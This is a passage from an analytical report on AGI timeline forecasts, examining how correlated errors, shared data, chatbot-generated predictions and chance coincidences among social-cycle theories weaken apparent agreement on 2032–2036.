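independent forecasts. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit this formula to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who called the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide "remarkably low". As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. If r is 0.6, eight forecasts are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and a thousand are worth less than 1.7. Two independent forecasts would be better than either.

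Close agreement can hide a large shared error, because the differences between forecasts reveal only the part of the error that they don't share. Suppose that eight forecast dates have a standard deviation of three years. How far their average is likely to be from the truth depends on r:

| Correlation of errors | Eight forecasts are worth | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 year |
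| 0.2 | 3.3 | 2 years |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 4 years |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 9 years |

A reader who sees only the eight dates can't tell which row applies.

Nobody appears to have measured r for AGI forecasts. That would require comparing forecasters' errors on many similar events, and AGI has not happened yet. The value of 0.6 is therefore an assumption, though other fields give some idea of what is plausible. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages it would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. In economic modelling, the correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.96.

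Those figures probably overstate the problem, because they compare the forecasts and not their errors. Two accurate forecasters will agree because both are close to the truth. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of people in a crowd. AGI forecasters are a smaller and better connected group than most crowds, so the correlation between their errors seems more likely to be above that range than inside it.

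Forecasts that use different data may still be only partly independent. In Broomell and Budescu's model, agreement between experts depends mainly on how closely their pieces of information are correlated with each other. Computing power, benchmark scores, time horizons and AI companies' revenue have all risen steeply since 2022. Extrapolating revenue and extrapolating benchmark scores could therefore both give a date near 2030, and both dates would be wrong if the boom behind the two trends ended.

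Overlap can also be a sign of knowledge. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) examined 100 participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. The group was diverse, but the superforecasters in it knew more, so their information inevitably overlapped more with everyone else's. A low correlation is not a good sign if it comes from ignorance or careless guessing.

How confident a combined forecast should be depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If several people lean the same way for different reasons, the combined probability should be further from 50% than their average. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), this adjustment should be smaller when forecasters collaborate, share resources or face a difficult problem. All three conditions apply to AGI forecasts, so they should be adjusted less.

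The formula also assumes that errors scatter evenly around the truth. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) tested this assumption on individual forecasts from the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that it did not hold. Averaging can't remove a bias that most forecasters share. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, superforecasters and experts both gave low probabilities to the benchmark results that AI later achieved.

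### When AI systems do the forecasting

The only large measurement of correlated errors here concerns language models. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Competing companies built the three models, but the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some questions may have been in the models' training data, but removing the most suspect questions left the correlation almost unchanged.

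Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found something similar when nine models judged how one sentence relates to another. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent judges.

Forecasts of AGI can agree because they draw on one another. In December 2025 Jim Shimabukuro, who edits an educational technology journal, asked eight chatbots when AI would surpass human intelligence and begin improving itself. ChatGPT's headline date was 2034 and Perplexity's was 2035, while Copilot, Grok and Gemini gave 2030. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Gemini all cited an October article in which Shimabukuro had collected earlier chatbot predictions, so their answers were partly based on what chatbots had already said.

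This matters more as people use AI to prepare forecasts. Language models from the same three companies drafted most of RAND's report, and the researchers say they watched for blind spots the models might share. Spiro compared Metaculus forecasts on 179 questions before and after the release of ChatGPT to see whether chatbots had influenced them. The forecasts moved towards what the models predicted, but mostly because both moved towards what actually happened. The test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence.

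### How much probability each forecast puts in the window

Two forecasters with the same median can hold very different beliefs. With a median in mid-2034, the hypothetical forecaster gives transformative AI a 3% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 if the forecast's spread (σ) is 0.5, and a 27% chance if it is 1.5. A government that had to be ready by 2030 could ignore the first forecast but would need to plan for the second.

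Agreement about 2032–2036 should therefore mean that several forecasters give those years a large share of the probability. The following table includes the forecasts in this report that supply enough points, or a complete curve, to estimate it:

| Forecast | Before 2032 | 2032–2036 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, AGI, 2011 | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| Cotra's model, 2020 | 9% | 8% | 83% |
| Davidson, AGI, 2021 | 5.5% | 2.5% | 92% |
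| Cotra, transformative AI, 2022 | 18% | 17% | 65% |
| AI Impacts respondents, HLMI, 2023 | 22% | 11% | 67% |
| AI Impacts respondents, HLMI, 2024 | 25% | 14% | 61% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, AGI, 2026 | 4% | 10% | 85% |
| Alexander, AGI | 39% | 15% | 45% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding. The estimates for Davidson, Alexander and Cotra's 2022 forecast spread the probability evenly between the years they named. Those for the two AI Impacts surveys and the institute's panel use lognormal curves, as in the earlier estimates, and Legg described his own forecast as lognormal.)

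None of these forecasts puts more than a 17% probability on 2032–2036. Legg, Alexander and the researchers surveyed in 2024 all put about 15% there, but Legg thought AGI would probably arrive before 2032, the researchers thought it would probably come after 2036, and Alexander's median is between those years.

The table may understate support for 2032–2036 because it leaves out Metaculus, Karpathy and Patel. Their central dates fall in that window, but a single date isn't enough to calculate a share. Any of them would need a distribution about as narrow as that of the hypothetical forecaster with σ = 0.5 to give those years a 50% chance.

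### Whether the dates have moved together

If the evidence were pointing ever more clearly at 2032–2036, forecasts should have gathered there during 2026. Four that people often cite changed as follows:

| | January 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | December 2030 | mid-2029 or earlier |
| Hassabis, AGI | 2030–2035 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, general AI | about 2033 | October 2032 |
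| AI Impacts respondents, HLMI | 2047 | 2042 |

The gap between the earliest and latest dates shrank from about 16 years to 13 or 14. But most of that change came from AI Impacts publishing a survey it had run in December 2024, so it doesn't reflect what researchers learned in 2026.

The other three dates moved apart. In January, Kokotajlo's median, the middle of Hassabis's range and the Metaculus date were within about two and a half years of each other, around the start of the window. They now span about four years, and only the Metaculus date is still in the window. All four forecasts moved earlier, which fits the direction that Sarma and colleagues emphasise, but agreement on the early 2030s weakened.

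### Social cycles that match by chance

Suppose that 20 theories of history each predict a turning point, and that none of them has any validity, so each date falls at random within a 40-year period. Any one date has a 5/40 = 1/8 chance of landing in a particular five-year window. The chance that at least three of the 20 do so is

1 − (7/8)²⁰ − 20 × (1/8) × (7/8)¹⁹ − 190 × (1/8)² × (7/8)¹⁸ ≈ 46%.

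Three theories that agree on 2032–2036 would therefore be unremarkable, even for someone who had named those years in advance.

If the person chooses the window after seeing the dates, they can always find one with at least three matches. Forty years contain eight separate five-year blocks, so at least one block must contain three or more of the 20 dates. The chance that some block has five or more is about 64%, compared with about 10% for a block named in advance.

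Loose matching makes coincidences even more likely. If dates up to two years outside the window also count, the window is effectively nine years long, and the chance of at least three matches rises from 46% to 86%. Many theories also include more than one date. Howe's has a beginning, a climax and a resolution, and the chance that at least one of three random dates falls in the original window is 33%, compared with 12.5% for a single date.

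The real theories' dates fall in 2032–2036 no more often than chance would predict. The earlier section on social cycles covered seven kinds of date: the sixth Kondratieff wave, Howe's crisis, Turchin's unrest, and the singularities in population, world output, evolutionary milestones and phases of technology. Only Howe's resolution, around 2033, clearly falls in the window, although the range for the Kondratieff wave includes those years. If seven dates were spread at random over 40 years, an average of about 0.9 would fall in the window.

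These theories also share authors. Korotayev worked on at least three of them, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among seven theories with no authors in common.

Since the joint window comes from comparing forecasts that already existed, the fair comparison is with a window that someone chose afterwards.

### Two illustrations

Psychohistory Engine's *2032 Predictions*, a page on a self-published conspiracy website, is an extreme example and not evidence about 2032. It claims that eight frameworks converge on 1 July 2032 "with zero coordination" and predicts a catastrophic failure of finance, electricity grids and AI. Further down the page, the number of frameworks changes to four, and later to three.

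One supposed sign is that 2020 and 2032 are 144 months apart, and 144 is in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. But counting 144 months from the release of ChatGPT gives November 2034, and counting 377 months, another Fibonacci number, from the attacks of September 2001 gives February 2033. Anyone who can choose from a few famous events and a few special numbers can find a combination that gives a date between 2032 and 2036.

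A satirical forum post does something similar on purpose, with three predictions of when AGI will arrive. The first starts with the 3,000 people who applied to an AI safety training programme in early 2025 and doubles that number every year until a tenth of humanity has applied, which gives 2039. The second extends the shrinking gaps between OpenAI's model releases until the company releases a new model every day, which gives September 2032. The third extrapolates the frequency of the word "apocalypse" in books, which gives 2139. The data are real and the arithmetic is roughly right, but none of the trends has anything to do with when AGI will arrive. Someone collecting support for 2032–2036 could quote the second result and leave out the other two.

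### What would make a match convincing

A convincing prediction would need to specify its dates before the evidence comes in, as Turchin's forecast of unrest did. For 2032–2036, someone would have to state now which events would count as a social turning point and which AI capability as transformative. Otherwise, almost any election, recession or new model in those years could seem to confirm the prediction.

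The forecasts would also have to depend on different evidence. One test is whether a single mistake could move both dates. If METR's time-horizon measurements were badly wrong, the AI Futures Project's dates would move, but a forecast based on how quickly companies put robots to work would hardly change. Agreement between those two would deserve more weight than agreement between the AI Futures Project and another forecast based on time horizons.

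A match between social and technological dates also needs a causal link to count as evidence. If AI causes the social turning point, an earlier AI date should mean an earlier social date, after allowing for the adoption lag. The dates in Howe's cycle don't depend on AI, so they can match an AI forecast made one year and miss one made the next without either theory being better or worse.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to lose to their competitors if they fell behind it. If AI companies plan their data centres around a shared date for AGI, such as 2034, their agreement could help them reach it by then, although wanting AGI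 by that date doesn't make it technically possible.

Finally, theories that don't name 2032–2036 have to be counted along with those that do. Suppose each of 20 theories had a 1/2 chance of naming the period if it really were a turning point, and a 1/8 chance of naming it at random. Each hit then multiplies the odds in favour of a real turning point by (1/2)/(1/8) = 4, and each miss multiplies them by (1/2)/(7/8) ≈ 0.57. If three theories hit and someone reports only those, they appear to have evidence of 4³ = 64 to 1 in favour. Including the 17 misses changes that to about 200 to 1 against.
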